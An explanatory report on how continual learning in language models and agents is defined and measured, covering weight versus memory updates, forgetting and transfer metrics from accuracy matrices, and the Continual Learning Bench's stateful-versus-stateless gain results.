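# Measuring partial progress in continual learning for language models and agents

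## What counts as continual learning in a deployed language model?

Continual learning is a system's ability to keep improving from experience after its release without losing what it could already do. A competent new employee learns this way on the job, but language models do so only partly, at best. Researchers disagree about what would count as continual learning and how much this limitation matters.

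The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of workplace tasks, traces the problem of continual learning to 1989, when researchers trained neural networks on one task after another and found that later training could overwrite earlier learning. In the 1990s, the goal expanded from preserving old learning to also using it to make new learning easier. In 2020, researchers showed another way for language models to learn, by picking up a task from a few examples in their input. From 2023, developers built on this with agents, which are language models that use tools, act over many steps, and can carry lessons from one job to the next.

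### Where experience goes after release

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. In most released models, the weights then stay fixed. Praising or correcting the model in a chat doesn't change them, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out.

The contents of a model's context window change during use. The context window is the text the model can read at one time, including instructions, history and retrieved notes. Suppose a coding assistant uses the wrong database for tests on Monday, and a developer tells it which one the tests need. The correction is now in the context window, and the assistant follows it for the rest of the session. This is in-context learning, in which material in the context window improves performance while the weights stay unchanged. The assistant normally loses this context when the session closes, so it makes the same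 mistake on Tuesday.

A correction made in one session can last beyond it in two ways. The harness, the software that gives a model tools and manages its context, can save the correction to external memory (notes, records or skill files stored outside the weights) and read it back in a later session. Claude's memory of its users works this way, using a separate database. Or a developer can collect sessions and train on them, so that the lesson becomes part of a later version of the weights.

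*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes four places where experience can persist: the context window, the model's activations, external memory, and weights that can still change after release. Activations are the internal states that a model computes as it reads, and systems often cache some of them to avoid recomputing them. Under this classification, a database record remains external memory even after the harness pastes it into a prompt. A cache of activations still counts as activations even when it is stored on a disk, because only the original model can process it.

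A weight update doesn't have to change the whole model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds a small set of trainable weights to a fixed base model. Transformer compares this to adding sticky notes to a cookbook, which works for small changes but wouldn't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Google's Titans design adds a small memory module that updates its own weights during use when it receives surprising input, while the main model's weights stay fixed.

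### The update rule

*Continual Learning Exam* covers these routes with one equation:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

The index $n$ counts learning updates, starting from 0, rather than tasks, because one task can prompt several updates and one update can draw on many interactions. The weights before update $n$ are $\theta_n$. The stored state, $s_n$, is what the learner keeps outside its weights, such as notes and skill files. The experience available to the update, $e_n$, consists of tool calls and their results, corrections, rewards, and any earlier records the system still holds. The update operator, $U_n$, is the procedure that takes $\theta_n$, $s_n$ and $e_n$ and produces new weights and a new stored state.

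For the coding assistant, $e_n$ is Monday's session with the developer's correction in it, and $U_n$ is the harness's routine for writing notes at the end of the day. The notes file gains a line and the weights do not move, so the rule reduces to

$$U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n) = (\theta_n, s_{n+1}).$$

If the firm instead trained the model on Monday's session and left the notes alone, the result would be $(\theta_{n+1}, s_n)$. A system can also update both the weights and the notes. The subscript on $U$ means that the update procedure itself can change. For example, the assistant might rewrite its own instructions for taking notes, which would alter every later update. The paper treats this as recursive self-improvement, separate from the ordinary accumulation of knowledge.

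No term in the equation refers to performance, so a harness that added the same useless sentence to a file every evening would satisfy it. The paper's definition of continual learning for agents therefore gives updates a purpose, which is to improve later work while preserving useful earlier abilities. Testing whether they do this requires at least four measurements.

### Four components, and how they come apart

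Follow the coding assistant from January to June. It has fixed weights and a notes file.

Retention means that a model can still recall and act on something it learned during deployment. Suppose a developer tells an assistant in January that every release needs a changelog entry in a certain format. If the assistant writes the entry in March without being reminded, it has retained the rule. If it can quote the rule when asked but leaves out the entry, it has only partly retained the rule, because it recalls the rule without acting on it.

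Knowledge updating means replacing a belief that has become false, along with any beliefs that depend on it, while leaving unrelated beliefs alone. In April the firm moves its releases to a new server. The assistant has to learn the new address and work out that the old rollback script no longer applies and that the logs are somewhere else. It should keep the changelog rule, which still holds.

Skill transfer is the effect of learning one task on performance at a different task. Suppose the assistant spent February finding slow database queries in the billing system, and in May it has to speed up a stock-control system written in another programming language. Transfer is positive if the February work helps, and negative if, for example, the assistant reuses a caching trick that was harmless in billing but makes the stock-control system show yesterday's counts.

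Forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability caused by later learning. By June the notes file holds dozens of pages on the firm's in-house framework, and the assistant has begun to use that framework's conventions wrongly in ordinary scripts of the kind it wrote correctly in January. If the scripts had instead become harder by June, a lower success rate would not show forgetting, because later learning would not have caused it.

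Progress on one component can leave another unchanged or make it worse. An assistant that keeps excellent notes but has no procedure for revising them will still remember the old server in April and send every release there. Its good retention causes this error, because an assistant with no note would have had to look up the address. It may also keep a record of every billing fix without those records helping it with stock control.

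The same splits occur in real systems. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites earlier findings that successfully editing one fact in a model's weights can degrade unrelated general abilities, so a single operation can both update knowledge and cause forgetting. It also cites work in which models lost domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension over successive rounds of instruction training. A single score for "learning" would average such gains and losses together. Whether one underlying ability could eventually improve all four components is an open question that the definitions don't settle.

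### Stability and plasticity

These trade-offs come from an old tension between stability (keeping what is still useful) and plasticity (taking in what is new). Improving one often worsens the other.

The same weights support many abilities, so a change that helps with one can disturb the rest. Researchers call the severe form catastrophic forgetting. Transformer contrasts this with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in patterns that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly.

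A notes file appears to escape the problem, because adding a line deletes nothing. The escape is only partial. As the file grows, an old entry can sink so far down the search results that the harness never retrieves it, and for practical purposes the assistant has lost it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this functional forgetting. Its account of the four places comes down to the following:

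| Where the learning sits | Taking in something new | Keeping it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Almost immediate | Until the session ends | Long histories weaken the model's attention; summaries lose detail for good |
| Activations | Fast, with no need to turn them back into text | While the saved state lasts, and only for the same model | People can hardly inspect a single fact, let alone correct it |
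| External memory | Quick, one record at a time | Across sessions | Stale and conflicting entries pile up; useful ones drop out of reach |
| Weights and adapters | Slow and costly, because it takes training | Durable, with no lookup needed | New training damages other abilities; removing one lesson is hard |

External memory also fails when the harness supplies a note that has nothing to do with the request. The essay *Coasean economics of agent swarms* says that Claude's memory system routinely ties unrelated questions, such as one about fruit flies, to the user's job search. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports nearly the opposite, that Claude ignores irrelevant notes while Kimi K2.5 always works them into its answers. Both are impressions from individual users, so they cannot rank the two models, but they do show why a full memory store is poor evidence of learning.

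### The dispute over what would count as success

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, is the best-known advocate of the view that this gap holds AI back. Transformer reported that in June 2025 he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and did not expect a solution within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed with him. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic, saying in August 2025 that some evidence suggested the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, went further and predicted that in 2026 continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way".

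Others doubted that anyone needed to solve continual learning. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI wrote that continued scaling would produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a more modest claim, which could be true even if Lambert is wrong, that models stuck at roughly their current level would still transform the world.

Patel and Amodei debated this in February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel's video editors spend months learning his tastes and his audience's. As a test, he asked when he would have no preference between a human editor and an AI that had each been on the job for six months. Amodei guessed one to three years, which he called a hunch at about even odds.

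Amodei based his case on the context window. A million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) can hold what would take a person days or weeks to read. He described in-context learning as similar to human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". Together with ordinary training, he said, it "may just be enough" for the very powerful AI he expects. He gave coding as an example, saying that users of coding agents seldom complain that the model has not spent a year at the company. Patel objected that code may be unusual because the codebase itself is a written memory of the job, and he did not know how many other jobs have one. Amodei answered that the codebase then shows what context can do, since an engineer might need six months to learn it and the model reads it straight into context. That answer works for code, where the repository records what the engineers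 decided, but Patel's objection still applies to work without such a record. For example, an editor has no equivalent file showing why they cut one anecdote and kept another.

Patel also said that models get worse as contexts grow very long. Amodei answered that this can happen when a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones, and he regarded longer contexts as an engineering problem. He added that Anthropic was working on continual learning proper, meaning a single model that learns on the job, and he saw a "good chance" of solving it within a year or two. Two years from the interview is February 2028.

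Patel returned to the long-context argument in June 2026, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He first gave the case for it, which is that if an employee becomes useful after six months, a model might do the same with those six months in its context window. He then argued that if, as Amodei's explanation has it, training on short contexts does not carry over to long ones, training on office tasks may not carry over to building a company. He also objected that whatever a model learned in context would be wasted unless it returned to the weights, and that a store of activations cannot keep growing with every user. He thinks compression into weights is part of what makes learning general.

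*8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August, uses an analogy for learning through written notes. A beginner tries the saxophone and writes notes for the next beginner, who plays and adds more notes, and so on. However many beginners take a turn, none will play well on the first attempt. The analogy is good for skills that are hard to put into words. It is weaker for a coding assistant, which can already code and mainly needs notes on what is specific to the firm.

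This disagreement is partly about terminology. Patel's June essay reserves "continual learning" for weights that change through deployment, whereas the update rule above also counts changes in stored state. If the firm's assistant improved for a year through notes alone, that could be called continual learning under the benchmark's definition, but under Patel's it would show that continual learning had been unnecessary. The remaining empirical disagreement is over whether updates to $s$ alone can match the performance that updates to $\theta$ might bring.

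Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed favour constant updating. They think the world is too complex for any fixed approximation to stay adequate, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". An opinion column in Mint, *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, suggests that probably only safety concerns keep constantly updating models off the market. It cites a 2025 MIT paper in which a small model wrote its own training notes, updated its weights on them, and went from solving none of a set of puzzles to solving over 70%. That is a large gain in plasticity, but stability is the harder part of continual learning, and the column reports no measure of it.

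*Prosaic Continual Learning* sets a lower bar than any of these and expects better notes, memory and long contexts to make a modest version "quite useful over 2026 and 2027". *Continual Learning Exam* uses five cumulative tiers instead of a single bar. At the first tier, fixed rules determine what the agent learns from and how it stores what it learns. At the second, the agent makes those decisions itself within a familiar kind of task, and at the third it adapts its way of learning to unfamiliar fields. At the fourth it does research on problems that people set, and at the fifth it chooses the problems itself. The paper places current products such as Codex and Claude Cowork at the first tier, with signs of the second.

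Douglas's deadline is now less than three months away. In an August 2026 interview (published in Chinese translation as Huxiu's *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停*, 2026), he described handing a model one or two days of work and compared it to a junior team member. Eighteen months earlier he had been writing nearly all his code by hand. Models can now work alone for much longer, but this does not show whether a model does the job better in its sixth month than in its first. Patel was still writing about continual learning in the future tense in August. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, from October, argues that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments. In the *Continual Learning Exam*, where every model ran with fixed weights, the best system passed fewer than half of the levels. On this evidence the prediction has not come true so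 far, though "satisfying" is vague enough that Douglas could reasonably disagree.

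## How are forgetting and transfer calculated from a sequence of tasks?

Most published figures for forgetting and transfer are calculated from one kind of table. Researchers put a system through a task stream, a sequence of tasks in a given order. After each task, they test the system on every task in the stream, including those it has not reached yet. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) arranges the results in an accuracy matrix $R$, where $R_{i,j}$ is the score on task $j$ after the system has learned task $i$.

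Here is an invented example with three tasks and scores in percent:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| After learning task 1 | 80 | 30 | 20 |
| After learning task 2 | 84 | 85 | 35 |
| After learning task 3 | 60 | 80 | 90 |

Each row gives the system's scores at one point in time, and each column shows its scores on one task over time. The diagonal (80, 85, 90) gives the score on each task right after the system learns it. Entries below the diagonal are later scores on tasks it has already learned, and entries above are scores on tasks it has not yet learned.

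### Average accuracy, backward transfer and forward transfer

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato took three numbers from the matrix. Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, where $T$ is the number of tasks:

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i} = \frac{60+80+90}{3} = 76.7$$

Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on earlier tasks. It compares the final score on each task with the score straight after learning it:

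$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\right) = \frac{(60-80)+(80-85)}{2} = -12.5$$

The sum leaves out the last task because no task follows it. A negative result means later learning reduced performance on the earlier tasks overall.

Forward transfer is the effect of earlier learning on a task the system has not yet trained on. It compares the score just before training on a task with the untrained score, $\bar b_i$:

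$$\text{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\left(R_{i-1,i}-\bar b_i\right) = \frac{(30-25)+(35-20)}{2} = +10$$

This measures the system's head start on a task, but not whether it then learned the task faster or ended up better at it.

*Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) defines forward transfer differently, as the score straight after learning a task minus the score of a separate model trained on that task alone. Suppose separate models scored 86 on task 2 and 92 on task 3. Forward transfer would then be -1.5 instead of +10, because the system had a head start on both tasks but finished slightly behind the separate model on each. This comparison is informative, but *CORA* (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning agents, uses the head-start version because training the separate models roughly doubles the computing needed.

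### Forgetting and intransigence

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, measured forgetting from a system's best past score on a task, whenever that occurred. For task $j$ at the end of the stream,

$$f_j = \max_{l<T} R_{l,j} - R_{T,j}$$

and the forgetting measure is the average of $f_j$ over every task except the last. In the example, task 1 peaked at 84 and ended at 60, a loss of 24. Task 2 peaked at 85 and ended at 80, a loss of 5. The average is 14.5.

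Forgetting (14.5) is two points larger than the loss measured by backward transfer (12.5), entirely because of task 1. The score on task 1 rose from 80 to 84 after the model learned task 2, then fell to 60 after it learned task 3. Backward transfer measures the net loss of 20 from the original score of 80, while forgetting measures the full loss of 24 from the peak of 84. Chaudhry and colleagues made the same point with a task whose accuracy ran 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, where forgetting is 0.3 but the loss since first learning is 0.2.

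Backward transfer better summarizes whether performance on old tasks improved or declined overall, while the forgetting measure shows how much ability the system had and then lost. But noisy tests can inflate the forgetting measure because it uses the highest earlier score, and the highest of many scores is partly luck. Testing more often can therefore raise measured forgetting even if the system's ability never changes.

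A system can also avoid forgetting by refusing to learn. An assistant that never writes a note will never overwrite one. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore added intransigence, the inability to learn something new:

$$I_k = a_k^{*} - R_{k,k}$$

Here $a_k^{*}$ is the score on task $k$ of a reference model trained on the data from tasks 1 to $k$ all at once. If that model scored 93 on task 3, intransigence for task 3 would be 93 − 90 = 3. High forgetting indicates poor stability, while high intransigence indicates poor plasticity. The matrix alone isn't enough to calculate intransigence, because the reference model also has to be trained. For a large language model, this training may cost too much, and the paper allows an approximation in such cases.

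### Where the measures fit language models badly

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato built their measures for small networks. For handwritten digits, they used a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each and a stream of 20 tasks. Each task rotated the digits by a different angle or scrambled their pixels differently. The network started from random weights, and the researchers knew exactly where one task ended and the next began.

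A language model starts with much more knowledge than a randomly initialised one. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on database queries, software tools and simulated science experiments. The agent scored between 43% and 79% before learning anything from the stream. Subtracting a randomly initialised model's score would credit the stream with what the model learned in pretraining. The untrained row therefore has to hold the released model's scores. Even then, a high score on task 3 before the model reaches that task may reflect pretraining on similar material.

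The matrix also has no column for abilities outside the task sequence. A model could maintain its performance on all its new tasks and become worse at programming without any entry changing. *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* (2025) addresses this by testing code generation separately from backward transfer, which it calculates only on the tasks in its sequence.

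Deployed systems rarely have clear task boundaries either. The coding assistant from the previous section might fix a billing query, prepare a release and return to billing in one afternoon, so there is no clear point "after task 2" to fill in a row. *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale* (2025), a thesis on robots that keep learning, acknowledges that forward transfer and forgetting are not well defined when task boundaries are blurry.

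Even where boundaries exist, testing only at the boundaries can miss large losses. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022, *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*) tested image classifiers after every training step. Accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply when a new task began and then partly recovered, a pattern they called the stability gap. It appeared even in networks that also trained on stored examples of old tasks, a standard defence against forgetting. On a stream of 20 image tasks, one such network had an average accuracy of 32.9% at the end, but its lowest accuracy on each earlier task after learning it averaged 0.5%. Testing every 1,000 steps instead of every step put that second average at 3.6%, so even fairly frequent tests missed part of the drop.

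These were small classifiers learning through weight updates, so the result doesn't show that an agent with a notes file has the same gap. But the measurement problem would be the same. If the coding assistant garbled its release instructions on Tuesday and repaired them on Thursday, it would pass tests on Monday and Friday, although every release between Tuesday and Thursday could have failed. De Lange and colleagues proposed windowed forgetting, the largest fall in score within a set number of consecutive tests. The measure doesn't require task boundaries, but someone still has to repeat the same tests throughout.

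### What an average can hide

Backward transfer averages over tasks, so gains on some can offset losses on others. In *LifeMem*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several memory methods for agents. With one of these, AutoSkill, Qwen3-32b's score fell by 28.36% on data analysis but rose by 7.11% on tasks in simulated physical environments. Its average backward transfer was -6.17%, which looks like mild forgetting.

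Opposite changes can also cancel within a single task. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They compare answers to each question before and after training, counting changes from right to wrong as forgetting and changes from wrong to right as backward transfer. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right before training and 70 after, the accuracy matrix shows a 10-point drop, but the model may have lost 18 correct answers and gained 8.

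Some of those changes will be luck if the questions are multiple choice. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among $k$ options, and they estimate the share of questions that go from right to wrong by chance as

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,\left(1-\bar a^{\text{post}}\right)$$

where $\bar a^{\text{pre}}$ and $\bar a^{\text{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after training. The fraction estimates how many answers were lucky guesses before training, and the bracket is the chance of a wrong answer afterwards. With four options, the example gives (0.2 / 3) × 0.3 = 0.02, so about 2 of the 18 lost answers were probably lucky guesses. The correction is only as good as its assumption, since real models often favour a particular wrong answer.

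A low entry also doesn't show why the system failed. In *When Skills Remain but Access Fails*, Qiu, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained skills into a model's weights, then trained the model on a new set. At one point the model failed all 408 requests from an earlier set. When they named the skill that each request needed, it got 69.85% right. The name gave away part of the answer, but the original model got none of the requests fully right with the same help. Much of the learned skill was therefore still in the weights, even though the matrix entry was zero.

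### How agent papers have changed the formulas

For agents with fixed weights, each row of the matrix can represent a version of the harness instead of a version of the weights. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) uses average accuracy and the forgetting measure this way, but it includes the final score when finding the best score, so forgetting can never be negative. If task 1 in the example had ended at 90, Chaudhry and colleagues' formula would give -6, which is a gain, and this version would give 0.

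*SWE-Bench-CL* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, measures forward transfer against the agent's own score before any learning, instead of the score of a model with random weights. It also proposes a composite score with adjustable weights, which subtracts forgetting and adds backward transfer. When later learning damages an old task, forgetting normally rises and backward transfer falls, so the composite counts much of the same loss twice.

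Chen and colleagues also use the starting harness as their baseline. Their agent works through blocks of 50 tasks without being told where each block begins, though the researchers know. Plasticity is the score on a kind of task at the end of its block, minus the starting score. Stability is the negative of the sum of two losses, interference and forgetting. Interference is any fall below the starting score before the block for that kind of task begins. Forgetting is any fall between the end of that block and the end of the stream.

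Interference is a useful addition for language models because they start with abilities that they can lose before the stream reaches the relevant tasks. The split also shows how methods can reach the same final score differently. On one stream, the agent first had to learn to ask users for missing details, then to handle complete requests without asking needless questions. Chen and colleagues tried a method that retrieves lessons from past episodes and another, GEPA, that rewrites part of the agent's prompt. Both finished 4.5 points above the starting harness on average. But on the requests with missing details, GEPA had gained 15.5 points and then lost 13, while the retrieval method had gained 12.5 and lost 8. Chen and colleagues test only at the ends of blocks, so they would miss a temporary drop inside a block.

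Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From a Prompt to Repertoires*, compare each row with the one above it. They define plasticity as the change on the current task during its own stage, and stability as the average change on all earlier tasks during that stage. This shows which stage lowered scores on earlier tasks. When they ran GEPA on tool use, then financial questions, then biology, stability was -0.49 points at the financial stage and -11.82 at the biology stage.

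Applied to the example matrix, these choices give quite different numbers for the same losses:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backward transfer, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | (−20 − 5) / 2 | −12.5 points |
| Backward transfer, *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* | (−20 − 5) / 3, dividing by all tasks | −8.3 points |
| Backward transfer, *LifeMem* | (−20/80 − 5/85) / 2, as a relative change | −15.4% |
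| Stability, Chen and colleagues | −(20 + 5 + 0) / 3, with no interference | −8.3 points |
| Stability, Liu and colleagues | +4 at task 2; (−24 − 5) / 2 at task 3 | +4, then −14.5 points |

The same result can be reported as a backward transfer of -8.3 in one paper and -12.5 in another, so comparing papers is unreliable without checking their formulas. Relative changes need extra care because the same drop counts for more when the starting score is low. A fall from 10 to 5 is a 50% drop, while a fall from 90 to 85 is a drop of less than 6%.

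Testing every task after every training stage takes $T^2$ tests for a sequence of $T$ tasks, and for an agent each test can involve many steps and tool calls. *Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models* (2024) needed 12,561 evaluations per model in each set-up to measure backward transfer. Average backward transfer also depended heavily on the order of the domains, so a full matrix of results from one order may reflect that order as much as the model.

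*PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the full matrix by repeating a single task, the probe, at intervals along a stream of tasks. The agent doesn't learn from the probe. The benchmark measures forward transfer against the agent's first probe score, and backward transfer and forgetting against its probe score after a short warm-up on helpful tasks. Scores above the warm-up score count only towards backward transfer, and scores below it count only towards forgetting. If the warm-up score is 60 and the next two are 70 and 50, backward transfer and forgetting both equal 5, whereas the average change would be zero. This method needs fewer evaluations than the full matrix, but a single probe doesn't measure the agent's other abilities.

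*Continual Learning Bench* (2026), a benchmark from Berkeley and Snorkel AI, calculates stability and plasticity from gain, which is a system's score when it keeps its experience minus its score when it starts each task afresh. The benchmark's task sequences switch between variants of a task. Stability is the gain on the first task after a switch, and plasticity is the gain on later tasks within the same variant. A high stability score can mean that earlier lessons helped with an unfamiliar variant, which is closer to what Lopez-Paz and Ranzato called forward transfer than to the absence of forgetting.

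## How can learning be told apart from ability the model already had?

A strong model can score well on a task stream without learning anything from it. Suppose one agent scores 80% on every task, while another starts at 30% and rises to 60%. The first has the higher average but shows no sign of learning. The second may have learned, or the later tasks may have been easier. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) uses a similar pair of agents to show that a total score doesn't separate learning from starting ability.

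*Continual Learning Bench* tries to separate learning from ability the model already had, using the gain measure introduced in the previous section. It runs each system twice, once keeping its experience (the stateful run) and once starting every problem afresh (the stateless run).

### Tasks with something to learn

The two runs can differ only if earlier problems contain something useful for later ones. Most benchmarks consist of unrelated questions, so asking them in a row gives the model nothing to learn. Asawa gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition, where solving the first problem does little to help with the second. Recall tests have a different weakness, because they don't measure whether an agent can carry out a task correctly. When Microsoft (2026) released STATE-Bench, a benchmark of enterprise tasks, it argued that an agent can recall a name from 50 turns ago and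 still get the procedure for a customer's request wrong.

*Continual Learning Bench* admits a task only if it meets three criteria. First, the task must have headroom, a gap between a system's stateless score and the highest possible score that better general training should not be able to close. Second, its problems must share a hidden structure that a system can discover. Third, working through the earlier problems must provide evidence about that structure, such as error messages or failed tests. Two or three experts in the field then check whether each task is realistic and whether experience ought to help.

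Six tasks met these criteria, with 301 problems between them:

| Task | Problems | What there is to learn | Score on each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 40 questions | Table layout, naming and units | Share of the query budget saved; 0 if wrong |
| Bug fixing | 19 issues in two code repositories | Where the code sits and how to run its tests | Share of the step budget saved; 0 if unsolved |
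| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | Overlap between reported and true occupied spectrum |
| Disease forecasting | 20 datasets from five studies | Factors that predict survival across studies | Improvement over a flat forecast |
| Poker | 120 hands | Each opponent's fixed strategy | Profit |
| Sales forecasting | 12 years | Growth rates and the effect of price | Closeness to actual sales |

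The experts judged that systems could learn these structures, but nobody has yet published human scores on the tasks. So when every system does badly, as in disease forecasting, it's hard to know how much of the failure is due to the systems. The disease forecasting task also gives the agent no score between datasets, so it has little feedback to learn from.

### The database task

In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews using a database it has never seen. The designers made the database awkward in realistic ways. For example, a column called "vrf" marks verified purchases, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. If it answers correctly after $q$ queries, its reward is

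$$r = 1 - \frac{q}{15}$$

and a wrong answer earns 0.

Question 8 asks how many verified purchases there are in electronics. An agent that remembers the right table and column needs one query and scores 14/15, or 0.93. An agent starting afresh might need three queries and score 0.80, in which case experience adds 0.13.

After question 20, the designers migrate the database. They move current electronics prices to a new column but leave the old price column in place, so a query to the old column still runs without an error and returns outdated prices. An agent that relies on its memory could answer after one query and score 0, while a stateless agent that inspects the table and picks the new column could score 0.80. On that question, experience would have lowered the agent's score by 0.80.

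Other knowledge is still correct after the migration, so forgetting everything would also discard useful information. In an August 2026 talk about *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa said that the agent is told about the migration and gets feedback when its answers are wrong. Success on the test therefore depends less on noticing the change than on working out which beliefs it affects.

### Gain and normalised gain

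The benchmark calculates gain separately for each problem $t$:

$$g_t = r_t^{\text{stateful}} - r_t^{\text{stateless}}$$

Both runs use the same system on the same problem, so the problem's difficulty and the system's starting ability affect both rewards and largely cancel out. The sum of $g_t$ over the sequence is the total gain for a task.

Total gains are difficult to compare across tasks because one task pays in poker chips and another in spectrum overlap. *Continual Learning Bench* therefore divides by headroom:

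$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\text{stateful}} - \bar r^{\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{stateless}}}$$

The bars mark averages over the task, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible average. If the maximum is 0.90, a system that rises from 0.40 to 0.55 has a normalised gain of 0.15/0.50 = 30%, and so does a system that rises from 0.80 to 0.83 (0.03/0.10).

Dividing by headroom stops a strong system from looking like a poor learner just because it had little left to gain. It also puts the six tasks on one scale, so no task dominates the average because of its units. But it treats the two rises above as equal, even though the first is five times as large and would probably matter more to users.

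Normalised gain also magnifies noise when headroom is small. Suppose both stateless scores were 0.02 too low by chance, and the true values are 0.42 and 0.82. Correcting them lowers the first system's normalised gain from 30% to 27%, and the second's from 30% to 12.5%. Small headroom magnifies losses too. A drop of 0.10 is a normalised gain of −20% for a system that starts at 0.40, and −100% for one that starts at 0.80.

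The result also depends on the maximum. A perfect score in the database task requires answering every question correctly without any exploratory queries, including the first question, when the agent knows nothing about the database. In bug fixing, it requires fixing each issue in one step. No learner could reach 100% on these tasks, so a normalised gain of 25% does not mean that a system learned a quarter of what it could have.

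### What the systems gained

*Continual Learning Bench* tested 12 combinations of a model and a method for keeping experience. "Full history" keeps everything so far in the context window. With the notepad, the model writes its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step, and ACE updates a playbook after each problem. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that keep one long conversation and compress it as it grows. The margins are 95% confidence intervals, and the cost is for one run through all six tasks.

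| Model | How it keeps experience | Normalised gain | Normalised reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 22.3% ± 4.1 | $30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 19.0% ± 7.1 | $38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 3.5% ± 5.7 | $31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 15.1% ± 6.4 | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
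| GPT-5.4 | Codex (fewer runs) | 14.6% | 6.6% | $27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% ± 2.5 | 4.6% ± 2.7 | $62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 8.0% ± 3.3 | $14.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Full history | 19.5% ± 4.1 | 10.2% ± 4.4 | $49.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Full history | 16.4% ± 3.8 | 8.0% ± 4.7 | $7.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% ± 3.0 | −0.2% ± 3.4 | $13.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2% ± 3.8 | −5.6% ± 4.1 | $15.2 |

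Normalised reward measures how well a system performed rather than how much it improved. It compares every system with the same reference, GPT-5.4 running statelessly. A system needs to score well on both performance and improvement, because a weak system can improve a lot and still perform poorly.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history had the highest gain, 25.4%. The four highest gains have overlapping intervals, so their order is uncertain. Full history did better than most dedicated memory systems on the same model. With GPT-5.4, it gained more than twice as much as ACE at less than a third of the cost. But Mem0 matched its gain, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the notepad gained slightly more.

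In the same talk on *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa tentatively explained that an agent may become too confident in notes it has already written, making them harder to revise when new information arrives. Asawa also cautions that the tasks may be too short to expose the limits of keeping everything in context. The benchmark has not yet been used to test systems that update their weights, so its results don't show whether those would do better.

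A single average also hides large differences between tasks. The normalised gain calculated from the published scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with full history is 71% in sales forecasting, 25% in the database task, 24% in radio monitoring, 23% in bug fixing, 7% in disease forecasting and 3% in poker. Without sales forecasting, the average would be about 16%. In that task, the agent receives only one store's sales for the past year, so a stateful agent can build up a larger dataset than a stateless one. This is a real benefit of experience, but much of it could come from saving files.

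In poker, five of the 12 systems had negative gains, meaning they did worse with experience than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad won 317 big blinds (the standard betting unit) over 120 hands when it started each hand afresh, but 115 when it kept its notes. The same system had the highest gain of all in sales forecasting.

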